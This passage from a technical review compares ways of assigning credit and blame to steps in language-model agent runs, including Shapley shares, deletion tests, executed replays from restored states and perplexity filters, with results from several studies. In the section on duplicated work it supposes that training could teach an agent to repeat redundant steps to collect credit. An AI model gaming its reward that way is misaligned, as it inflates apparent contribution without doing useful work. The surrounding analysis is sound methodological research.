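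Audita also outperformed other methods on teams of language models solving grade-school maths problems. Its error was 0.170, compared with 0.223 for Shapley values and 0.589 for a language model reading the transcript. A version that never saw the correct answers did slightly better, at 0.159. Without the rule check, Audita's error was 0.408, the same as for single deletions, so the improvement on these runs came from judging fault. The search for joint causes added nothing measurable. In nearly all the failures, one agent made a mistake and another failed to correct it, so changing either would have helped.

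Redundancy may also be rare in accidents. Du and Chen collected 42 public records of robot accidents and found no case where two failures were each sufficient. Whenever several things had gone wrong, all of them were necessary for the accident. That makes sense for machines with several layers of protection, but it is weak evidence about successful agent runs, in which agents commonly check a fact twice.

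### Shares, grades and joint causes in one incident

One of the CulpaBench designs shows how the measures differ. Two planners each issue a dangerous command, and either would be enough. A dispatcher passes the commands on, and a robot carries them out. The accident needs the dispatcher, the robot and at least one planner. Leaving aside who broke a rule, the measures give:

| Participant | Single deletion | Joint causes | Grade | Shapley share |
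| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First planner | 0 | Cause together with the second planner | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Second planner | 0 | Cause together with the first planner | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Dispatcher | 1 | Cause alone | 1 | 5/12 |
| Robot | 1 | Cause alone | 1 | 5/12 |

A planner gets only 1/12 because its command completes the accident in two of the 24 orders, those where the dispatcher and the robot have already joined and the other planner has not. The grades add up to 3 and are not shares of a total.

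With only the two planners, as with the two readings in Run 1, the grade and the Shapley share would both be 1/2. They differ when a necessary step is added, because that step takes part of the Shapley total without changing the planners' grades. They also differ for two steps that are both necessary, each of which gets a grade of 1 but a Shapley share of 1/2.

Only the Shapley value handles partial contributions directly. Suppose source B in Run 1 was less useful, so that an agent with B alone was right 60% of the time. A would get ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.55, and B would get ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.25. Grades and joint causes need a yes-or-no outcome, so someone would first have to decide how high a success rate counts as success.

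One weakness of the grades is that a participant can lower its own by repeating a command. If one planner sends the same dangerous command twice and either copy is enough, then by Du and Chen's formula the smallest cause contains both copies and the planner's grade falls from 1 to 1/2. Du and Chen prove that a participant can't change its grade by splitting one command into several parts that are all needed, but their proof doesn't cover repetition.

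### The cost of testing groups

The most practical objection to these methods is that the number of groups doubles with every added step. Audita took 0.92 seconds with 8 candidate messages, 15 seconds with 12 and 62 seconds with 14. At that rate, 20 candidates would take over an hour and 30 would take about 47 days. Discarding messages that had no effect helps, but a long run can easily contain more than 30 steps that had one.

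Sampling random orders avoids the exponential growth, but the estimates are noisy and need many runs. With 20 orders of a 64-step run and 10 runs per group, the experimenter needs about 12,800 runs to explain a single run. Shah therefore intends the Shapley estimate for occasional use with a fixed budget. It would be hard to justify for every run in training.

Each group's score may also be unreliable. Jiang and colleagues had a language model grade answers against 206 criteria, three times each, at a temperature of zero. For the full team's answers, the three grades disagreed on 5.3% of the criteria. When they included the answers of every smaller group, 22.3% of the criteria had at least one disagreement. They removed such criteria from their main comparison, but someone investigating a real failure might not be able to.

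They propose avoiding reruns altogether. A language model reads one transcript, maps which pieces of content support the answer and which agents supplied them, and calculates Shapley shares from that map. On the medical questions, this method needed one-seventh as many model calls as scoring every group, and its shares had a rank correlation of 0.814 with the exact values.

Redundancy causes errors here too. In one case, two agents recognised a skin infection, but the model credited only one because it judged the other's wording too definite for the criterion. A transcript can't show a backup that never started, so this method doesn't help with preemption.

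### Groups that the policy would not produce

Many of the groups are off-distribution. The shares of 0.4 in Run 1 depend entirely on a run where the agent reads nothing and has to answer anyway. In a longer run, a typical group might keep an edit to a file but delete the step that found the file.

The usual response is to resample the missing steps from the policy, as Shah does. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, go further by keeping a recorded action only while the agent is in the same state as in the original run. If a change has led the agent to a different state, they sample a new action from the policy. When the replacements also come from the policy, every action in the edited run is one the policy could have produced in that state.

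These choices greatly change the credit in Run 1. If the agent's first step had the options listed for Run 2, starting again from that step would succeed with probability 0.868.

| Treatment of a group | Reading A | Reading B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the missing steps and answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Resample the missing steps, but force the kept ones | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
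| Resample the missing steps, and reuse the kept ones only if the history still matches | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 |

In the middle row, keeping either reading step guarantees a source, so the two steps remain interchangeable and share the 0.032. The forced step can still be odd, because the test may make the agent reread B just after reading it.

In the bottom row, changing the first step changes the history, so the agent no longer has to read B afterwards. The recorded reading of B counts only when the agent has already read A, and in that case it adds nothing. A therefore gets all the credit, and the values equal the ordinary advantages. Making every group natural has removed the equal division of credit that was the reason for testing groups.

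Li, Lee and Bareinboim developed their method for small simulated worlds, where an agent can return to an earlier state. A language model's state includes everything it has read and written, so after one change it may never match the original run again. Li, Lee and Bareinboim prove that credits of this kind give the same average training update as the original reward, which is a strong argument for using them in training. But their main benchmarks contain chains of necessary actions and single decisive choices, with no interchangeable causes, so they don't test how the method handles redundancy.

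One of those benchmarks also shows a practical problem with resampling groups of steps. The agent has to make the right choice at every step of a chain, and the chains ranged from 5 to 25 steps. Performance fell on the longest chains because random replacements almost never produced a successful run. If each replacement is right half the time, a run with ten replaced steps still succeeds only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

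The replacement policy also matters here. In a small maze, the agent had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With a random replacement policy, all 13 actions got similar credit. With one that could already walk to the goal but did not account for walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit.

### Paying for duplicated work

Equal shares may also reward needless duplication. In Run 1, the agent already had what it needed when it read B, yet the deletion-based Shapley value gives that reading 0.4. If training reinforced steps in proportion to their shares, the agent could learn to keep reading after it had found the answer. Duplicates also take credit from other steps. If the agent read B a second time, the three readings would get 0.267 each, so the two readings of B would have two-thirds of the credit given to the three readings.

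The total stays at 0.8 however often the agent repeats itself, so repetition can't increase the reward for the whole run. An individual redundant step can still receive positive credit.

A penalty for each step does little to reduce the Shapley credit for a duplicate. With a penalty of 0.05 per reading, the second reading, B, lowers the net reward from 0.85 to 0.80. B's Shapley share is still ½ × 0.75 + ½ × (−0.05) = 0.35, because the Shapley value gives equal weight to the order in which B comes first. Since the actual order is known, a training method can instead credit each step with the change in net reward when it occurred. A then gets 0.75 and B gets −0.05, which discourages the duplicate.

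This makes the Shapley value a questionable training signal for redundant steps in a sequence, but equal shares can still be appropriate for other purposes. An investigator who wants to know which sources could have supported the answer has no reason to favour the one the agent opened first. When agents work at the same time, there may be no order to use.

### Several defensible causes

People who read the same failed run often disagree about where it went wrong. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 289 logs of agent teams to three experts, who marked every step they thought had led to the failure. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, two analysts blamed different steps because one expected the agents to start with a web search and the other thought it acceptable to start by writing code.

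In and colleagues keep every expert's answer and rank the steps by the proportion of experts who marked them. They also found that language models, sampled several times, identified many of the same steps as the experts. They attribute the very low scores on earlier benchmarks such as Who&When largely to accepting only one step as correct.

If two of the three experts blame a step, that doesn't mean it caused two-thirds of the failure, and none of them changed the run to test the step's effect. But the experts also wrote down what the agent should have done at each step they marked, which amounts to choosing a replacement step. An experimenter could insert each suggestion separately and let the agents continue. If the web search and the better code each made the run succeed on its own, each expert would have found a but-for cause, and they would disagree only about which one to fix.

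## Replaying agents from a restored state with a different step

An executed replay returns the agent and its environment to the point just before a step, takes a different step there, and continues to a new outcome. For example, an experimenter might insert an expert's suggested step and let the agents carry on. When the policy supplies both the replacement and all the later steps, it could have produced the new run by itself, so the test avoids the off-distribution histories that distort deletion tests.

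Rejecting repeats of the original step does not solve the problem of redundancy and backups. In Run 1, the effects of replacing the two readings still add up to only 0.064, while having a source is worth 0.8. To measure the full 0.8, an experimenter has to stop the agent from reading anything, because the policy seldom skips reading by itself.

### Measuring the same steps twice

Nobody knows the true effects of the steps in a real run, but an experimenter can measure the same steps twice and check whether the results agree. Haiyue Zhang did this in ALFWorld with a 7-billion-parameter model. The figures below come from the current version of *Credit Without Ground Truth*, whose conclusions differ from those of the August 2026 version. Zhang took 43 recorded runs and chose four steps spread across each, 172 in all. At each step, Zhang ran 16 fresh continuations from the original action and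 16 from each of four alternatives sampled from the policy. Zhang then repeated the whole measurement with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations (43 × 4 × 5 × 16 × 2).

A step's effect here is the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the four alternatives. The table compares the second measurement, always with 16 continuations per action, with the first at different sizes:

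| Continuations per action in the first measurement | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Average absolute difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

Pearson correlation compares the sizes of the effects, while Spearman correlation compares only their order. More continuations greatly improved agreement on size but barely improved agreement on order, probably because a few steps had large effects that both measurements found, while most had effects near zero, whose order was mostly noise. The 95% interval for the Spearman figure is wide, from 0.134 to 0.517.

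The order was more consistent within a single run. Of the 258 pairs of steps from the same run, 108 were tied in at least one measurement. The two measurements agreed on which step had the larger effect in 103 of the other 150 pairs (69%), compared with 50% expected from guessing.

Only 3 of the 172 effects were distinguishable from zero. Zhang's test is strict because it computes a separate interval for each of the five actions and then combines their worst cases, which makes the typical interval 0.589 wide. A less strict test would probably find more effects, but not small ones. At a success rate of 5%, near the average for the failed runs, 16 continuations per action give a standard error of about 0.06, so effects below roughly 0.12 would be hard to detect.

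### Why a measured zero is not an idle step

In an earlier and broader part of the audit, Zhang tested 2,034 steps with three continuations per action. At 266 of them, the policy didn't produce four different valid alternatives in 300 attempts, so Zhang left their effects undefined instead of recording them as zero. The policy was more confident in its action at these steps than at the rest, so the results omit many of the steps that the agent nearly always takes, some of which may be essential.

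Of the remaining 1,768 steps, 1,228 had a measured effect of exactly zero. At 1,184 of these, every continuation failed, whichever action it started from. But three straight failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, because an agent with that rate would fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. Even 16 straight failures would be compatible with a rate of up to 17%. When Zhang remeasured 105 of the zeros with 16 continuations, 31 of the estimates became nonzero, but none could be statistically distinguished from zero.

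A step's measured effect can also be zero because of what the agent does later. If a weak agent finds the right object and then nearly always fails to use it, finding the object will hardly change its success rate. A more capable agent continuing from the same point might succeed because of that step.

A nonzero result can be just as uninformative. With three continuations for each of five actions, the effect can be zero only if the total number of successes is a multiple of five. If just one of the 15 continuations succeeds, by luck, the effect is 1/3 if it followed the original action and −1/12 if it followed an alternative. Zhang calculated that 509 of the 540 nonzero results had to be nonzero because of this kind of arithmetic. The share of steps with a nonzero effect is therefore a poor guide to how many steps mattered.

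### Agreement in a shorter workflow

*The Trace Is the State* reports much better agreement. Chen and colleagues tested a pair of agents, one that plans the solution to a maths problem and one that writes it out. They sampled alternative messages from the policy at the same decision point and ran the rest of the workflow from each one. With four continuations per message, the rankings correlated at 0.69 with reference rankings based on 16. Two independent sets of reference rankings correlated with each other at 0.73. Rankings from a critic trained on the same runs correlated with the reference at only 0.29.

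Four continuations were therefore nearly as good as 16 for this purpose. The 0.73 is a practical rather than a strict ceiling because both references are noisy. Under the usual approximation for independent errors, a perfect ranking would have an agreement of about √0.73, or 0.85, with either reference.

These figures are not directly comparable with Zhang's 0.33. Chen and colleagues ranked different messages at one point in one problem, while Zhang ranked different steps across 43 runs. Also, only one message followed the plan in the maths workflow, whereas an ALFWorld run could last 50 steps.

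Chen and colleagues also derived how noisy such a credit should be. With n alternatives and c continuations of each, its variance is

(σ²/c) × n/(n − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the outcome after a given message. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula. In six workflows with 2 to 10 decision points, the observed variance was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted one. If half of all continuations succeed and there are four alternatives, the standard deviation is 0.29 with four continuations and 0.14 with 16. Alternatives with very different success rates are then easy to rank, but those a few percentage points apart are not. Longer workflows are harder mainly because the same budget has to cover more decision points.

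Agreement between two replays shows that a measurement is repeatable, but the measurement may still be wrong. Both replays use the same policy, alternatives and restored state, so they share any error in those.

### What has to be restored

A replay from a recorded history is exact if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. Chen and colleagues add that a truly random component can be redrawn instead, which adds noise but not bias. They offer no guarantee if something that affects the run is neither recorded nor redrawn, such as the state of an outside system that the text can't restore.

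A component missing from a snapshot can be hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested snapshots of 24 states in a simulated environment where tool calls failed at random. A fixed script, not a language model, chose the actions. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always behaved identically, but they differed from the original live run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 of 24 when 20% failed.

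The environment drew its tool failures from a stream of random numbers, and the snapshot didn't include the position in that stream. Each restored copy therefore started the stream from the beginning, while the live run continued from partway through. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates. Rebuilding the state by repeating the recorded actions from the beginning also worked, because that used up the same random numbers.

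The script retried failed calls until they succeeded, so the final grade was the same in every version. Checking only the outcomes would not have revealed the mismatch. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such a mismatch changes how a language-model agent behaves.

How much the position in the random stream matters depends on the claim. To estimate an average effect, the continuations need to sample the environment's randomness fairly, but they don't need to repeat the original run's random draws. If every copy restarts the stream from the same seed, however, they may all meet the same tool failures, and 16 continuations would then sample that randomness little better than one. A claim about what would have happened in a particular run requires the original position.

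Replays can also fail for reasons other than randomness. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, but the program kept using a version held in memory. It gave no error, and only a direct comparison of the restored state with the saved one revealed the problem. They recommend that researchers measure and publish how often an unedited restored run matches the live one. They found no such published figure for any of the replay methods they reviewed.

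Small errors in restoring a state can matter because the measured effects are often small. Meng and colleagues prove that if the restored continuations differ from the intended ones by at most δ in total variation, a credit can be wrong by up to 2δ. A δ of 0.02 would allow an error of 0.04, which is larger than the advantage of 0.032 for reading A in Run 2. Their snapshots save the state of the tools, the search index, internal counters and random-number generators, none of which the agent can see.

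To deal with randomness, Li and colleagues ran the known correct patch for each task three times before training their software agents, with different random seeds and test orders. They dropped any task whose results varied, which removed 6.8% of the candidates from one source and 9.4% from another. This makes the final grades more trustworthy, but it doesn't check whether a state restored partway through a run matches the original.

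Reusing the model's random numbers has another problem, because the same token can mean different things in different situations. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent that picks option 2, hiding from a bear. In the altered game it meets a lion, and option 2 is now to confront it. Reusing the random numbers makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, even though its original choice was cautious. Pona and colleagues instead classify the original action by its meaning and carry that meaning over, which makes the cautious options more likely. The result then depends on the categories the experimenter chooses.

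### A repaired history in a damaged environment

Perfect restoration doesn't help if the experimenter then edits only half of the situation. Take the agent that deletes a configuration file by mistake and then restores it. Suppose we return to the moment after the deletion and remove the mistake from the agent's history, but leave the file missing. With invented success rates, the comparison might look like this:

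| History the agent sees | Configuration file | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Includes the deletion | Missing | 0.9 |
| Deletion removed | Missing | 0.2 |
| Deletion removed | Present | 0.9 |

Comparing the first two rows again makes the deletion look helpful. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that a repaired history paired with a damaged environment is off-distribution. The policy would almost never reach a state where the file is gone and nothing in its history explains why.

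The comparison measures the effect of changing what the agent is shown while the world stays as it is, which Pearl calls a controlled direct effect. It could test whether a record of past errors discourages an agent. To measure the effect of the mistake itself, we have to compare the first and third rows, either by replaying from before the deletion or by repairing the file along with the history. Here that effect is zero, because the agent recovers.

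### Choosing the replacement step

Even when the state is restored faithfully, a replay's result depends on what replaces the original step. Li and colleagues' method never repeats the original action. It tests up to four steps per run, favouring those where the policy was uncertain and those that change files. It skips steps where the policy was nearly certain, because the policy would almost never take any alternative there. Skipped steps keep the ordinary credit for the whole run. Zhang leaves the credit for such steps undefined, and Surio and colleagues give a step zero credit when its resample is identical, so the three methods could each treat the same step differently.

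Varying the sampling temperature between 0.5 and 1.0 made little difference to the trained agent, but higher temperatures gave worse results. Training evidently still works when the measured effects change slightly, as they did at a lower temperature in Run 2, but we can't infer from this which temperature gives the right value for a step.

Of 20,000 replacements that Li and colleagues logged, 12% were invalid and failed immediately. Comparing a step with one of these is like comparing the reading of A with an uninformative step, and it can make the original step look better than it was. Filtering out the invalid replacements raised the success rate after training only from 36.2% to 36.4%, which is one extra task on a benchmark of 500, and the comparison used a single training run. Invalid replacements did no obvious harm, but this comparison would not have revealed a small effect.

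Meng and colleagues draw feasible alternatives differently. Their agents answer questions by searching, reading passages and checking claims. An earlier, fixed version of the model proposes replacement actions based only on the history before the step, and the method rejects any that the tools would not accept. If several proposals in a row are rejected, the replacement is to give no answer. The proposing model is not given the action the agent took, because a replacement that depends on that action can mislead training. The replacement may therefore be the same action, and two equally useful searches get equal credit.

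An experimenter can also look for the best alternative instead of a typical one. In 30 failed runs, Zhang used various credit scores to choose which of four steps to change. Zhang used one set of continuations to pick the most successful of the four alternatives at that step, and a second set to measure how well it did. Using the same continuations for both would exaggerate the benefit, because the best of four noisy results is partly due to luck. With two of the scores, the success rate rose from 1.7% when the agent repeated its original action to 10.2% when it took the chosen alternative.

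This doesn't show that the credit scores found the right steps. Changing a randomly chosen step in the same way gave a success rate of 6.9%, and the difference of 3.3 percentage points has an interval from −2.1 to 13.3, which includes zero. The replays found better actions, but the credit scores may not have helped.

Replacing a step with a known correct one goes further still. In *Rollout-Time Intervention*, a model that can see the scoring criteria rewrites the agent's faulty steps, but only if every attempt at the task has failed. If the corrected run succeeds, the original run could have been rescued at that step. The agent might almost never have found the correction itself, so the result is weak evidence of how the step it took compares with those it usually takes.

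### Perplexity as a measure of distance from the policy

*Rollout-Time Intervention* therefore checks how likely the policy was to write each corrected step. It removes the hints that the correcting model saw, gives the policy only the ordinary history, and computes the perplexity of the corrected text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

If the policy gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Higher perplexity means the policy was less likely to write the text. The method discards corrections whose perplexity is above a threshold to keep training stable, since very unlikely text can produce erratic updates or ones that the training method cuts off. Perplexity could also measure how unusual the edited runs in TrajEvolve are.

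Perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide a single very unlikely token. Suppose a corrected step has 50 tokens. The policy gives 49 of them a probability of 0.9 and gives the token that names the tool a probability of 0.0001. The perplexity is only 1.33, compared with 1.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9, yet the policy would choose that tool once in 10,000 attempts. A perplexity threshold loose enough to allow for differences in wording could easily accept this step. An ordinary action in unusual words could also fail the threshold. Looking at the least likely tokens, or at the total probability of all the ways to request the same tool, would help with both problems.

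Perplexity also can't detect a mismatch between the text and the environment. In the missing-file example, the agent's next command may look normal given the repaired history. Nothing in the text indicates that the file is gone, so perplexity can be low even though the situation as a whole is off-distribution.

### Training gains and the credit of single steps

Replay-based credit seems to help with training. Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. It solved 41.7% of them, compared with 36.4% after training with uniform credit on the same number of ordinary runs. Replays take extra time, but uniform-credit training reached only 36.7% when it ran for just as long on the same hardware.

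A smaller experiment with equal computing time tested whether the benefit came simply from finding more successful runs. One version used the replays to replace a failed run whenever the alternative succeeded. It solved 34.4% of the issues, compared with 36.2% when the replays set the credit and 33.3% with no replays. The outcome differences therefore seem to carry useful information about which actions to reinforce.

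The credit for any one step is still very noisy, because the method runs only one alternative and subtracts its outcome from the original outcome. Suppose a step makes no difference and the agent succeeds 40% of the time either way. The two outcomes will differ with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the step will get a credit of 1 or −1 nearly half the time. Over thousands of runs these errors cancel out, and training can work well. Li and colleagues say that their checks on the selected steps do not prove causality for each step.

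Meng and colleagues' method makes the gap between averages and single steps even wider. Replaying every step would cost too much, so a predictor estimates each step's credit, and the method replays a random sample to correct the predictions. If the predicted credit is d, the probability of a replay is q, and the replay gives a difference of D, a replayed step gets

d + (D − d)/q

and any other step keeps d. Take d = 0.2, q = 0.25 and a difference that is always 1. A replayed step gets 0.2 + 0.8/0.25 = 3.4, and the rest get 0.2. The average is 0.25 × 3.4 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 1, which is correct, but no step ever receives a credit of 1. A credit of 3.4 isn't even possible as a difference between two success rates.

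They also found that more accurate credit can be slightly worse for training. In a small artificial environment where they could calculate the true credits, the predictor alone had a typical error of 0.116. Replaying all steps with equal probability reduced this to 0.065. Concentrating replays on the steps that most affected the update gave a slightly larger error, 0.067, but reduced the squared error of the training update by 7%.

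Their agent gave a right answer with complete supporting evidence 56.7% of the time on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA and 36.8% of the time on another, MuSiQue. This was 4.2 and 3.9 percentage points better than a method with the same access to replays that used a learned score without the correction. The improvement built up over many updates. When they gave two methods the same starting model and the same replays for a single update, the differences were 0.12 and 0.36 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The correction can't repair wrong outcome labels. When 20% of the verifier's labels were wrong, the success rate on MuSiQue dropped to 30.2%, about the same as for the uncorrected method.

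So an agent can improve even if most of its individual credits are wrong or they rank the steps within a run poorly. The ranking can be poor because a different offset at each decision point changes it without changing the average update. Zhang's low rank correlation is therefore not evidence against using replays for training.

A more direct test is to train with the same credits assigned to the wrong steps. Zhang trained seven versions of an agent, including some with shuffled or inverted credits, and tested each on 128 new tasks with three random seeds. The results were inconclusive because the smallest differences the experiment could reliably detect ranged from about 8 to 36 percentage points. The credit rules also changed the amount of training, from 8 to 112 optimiser steps per round on the same budget, so even a clear winner might have won because it trained more rather than because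 its credits were more accurate.
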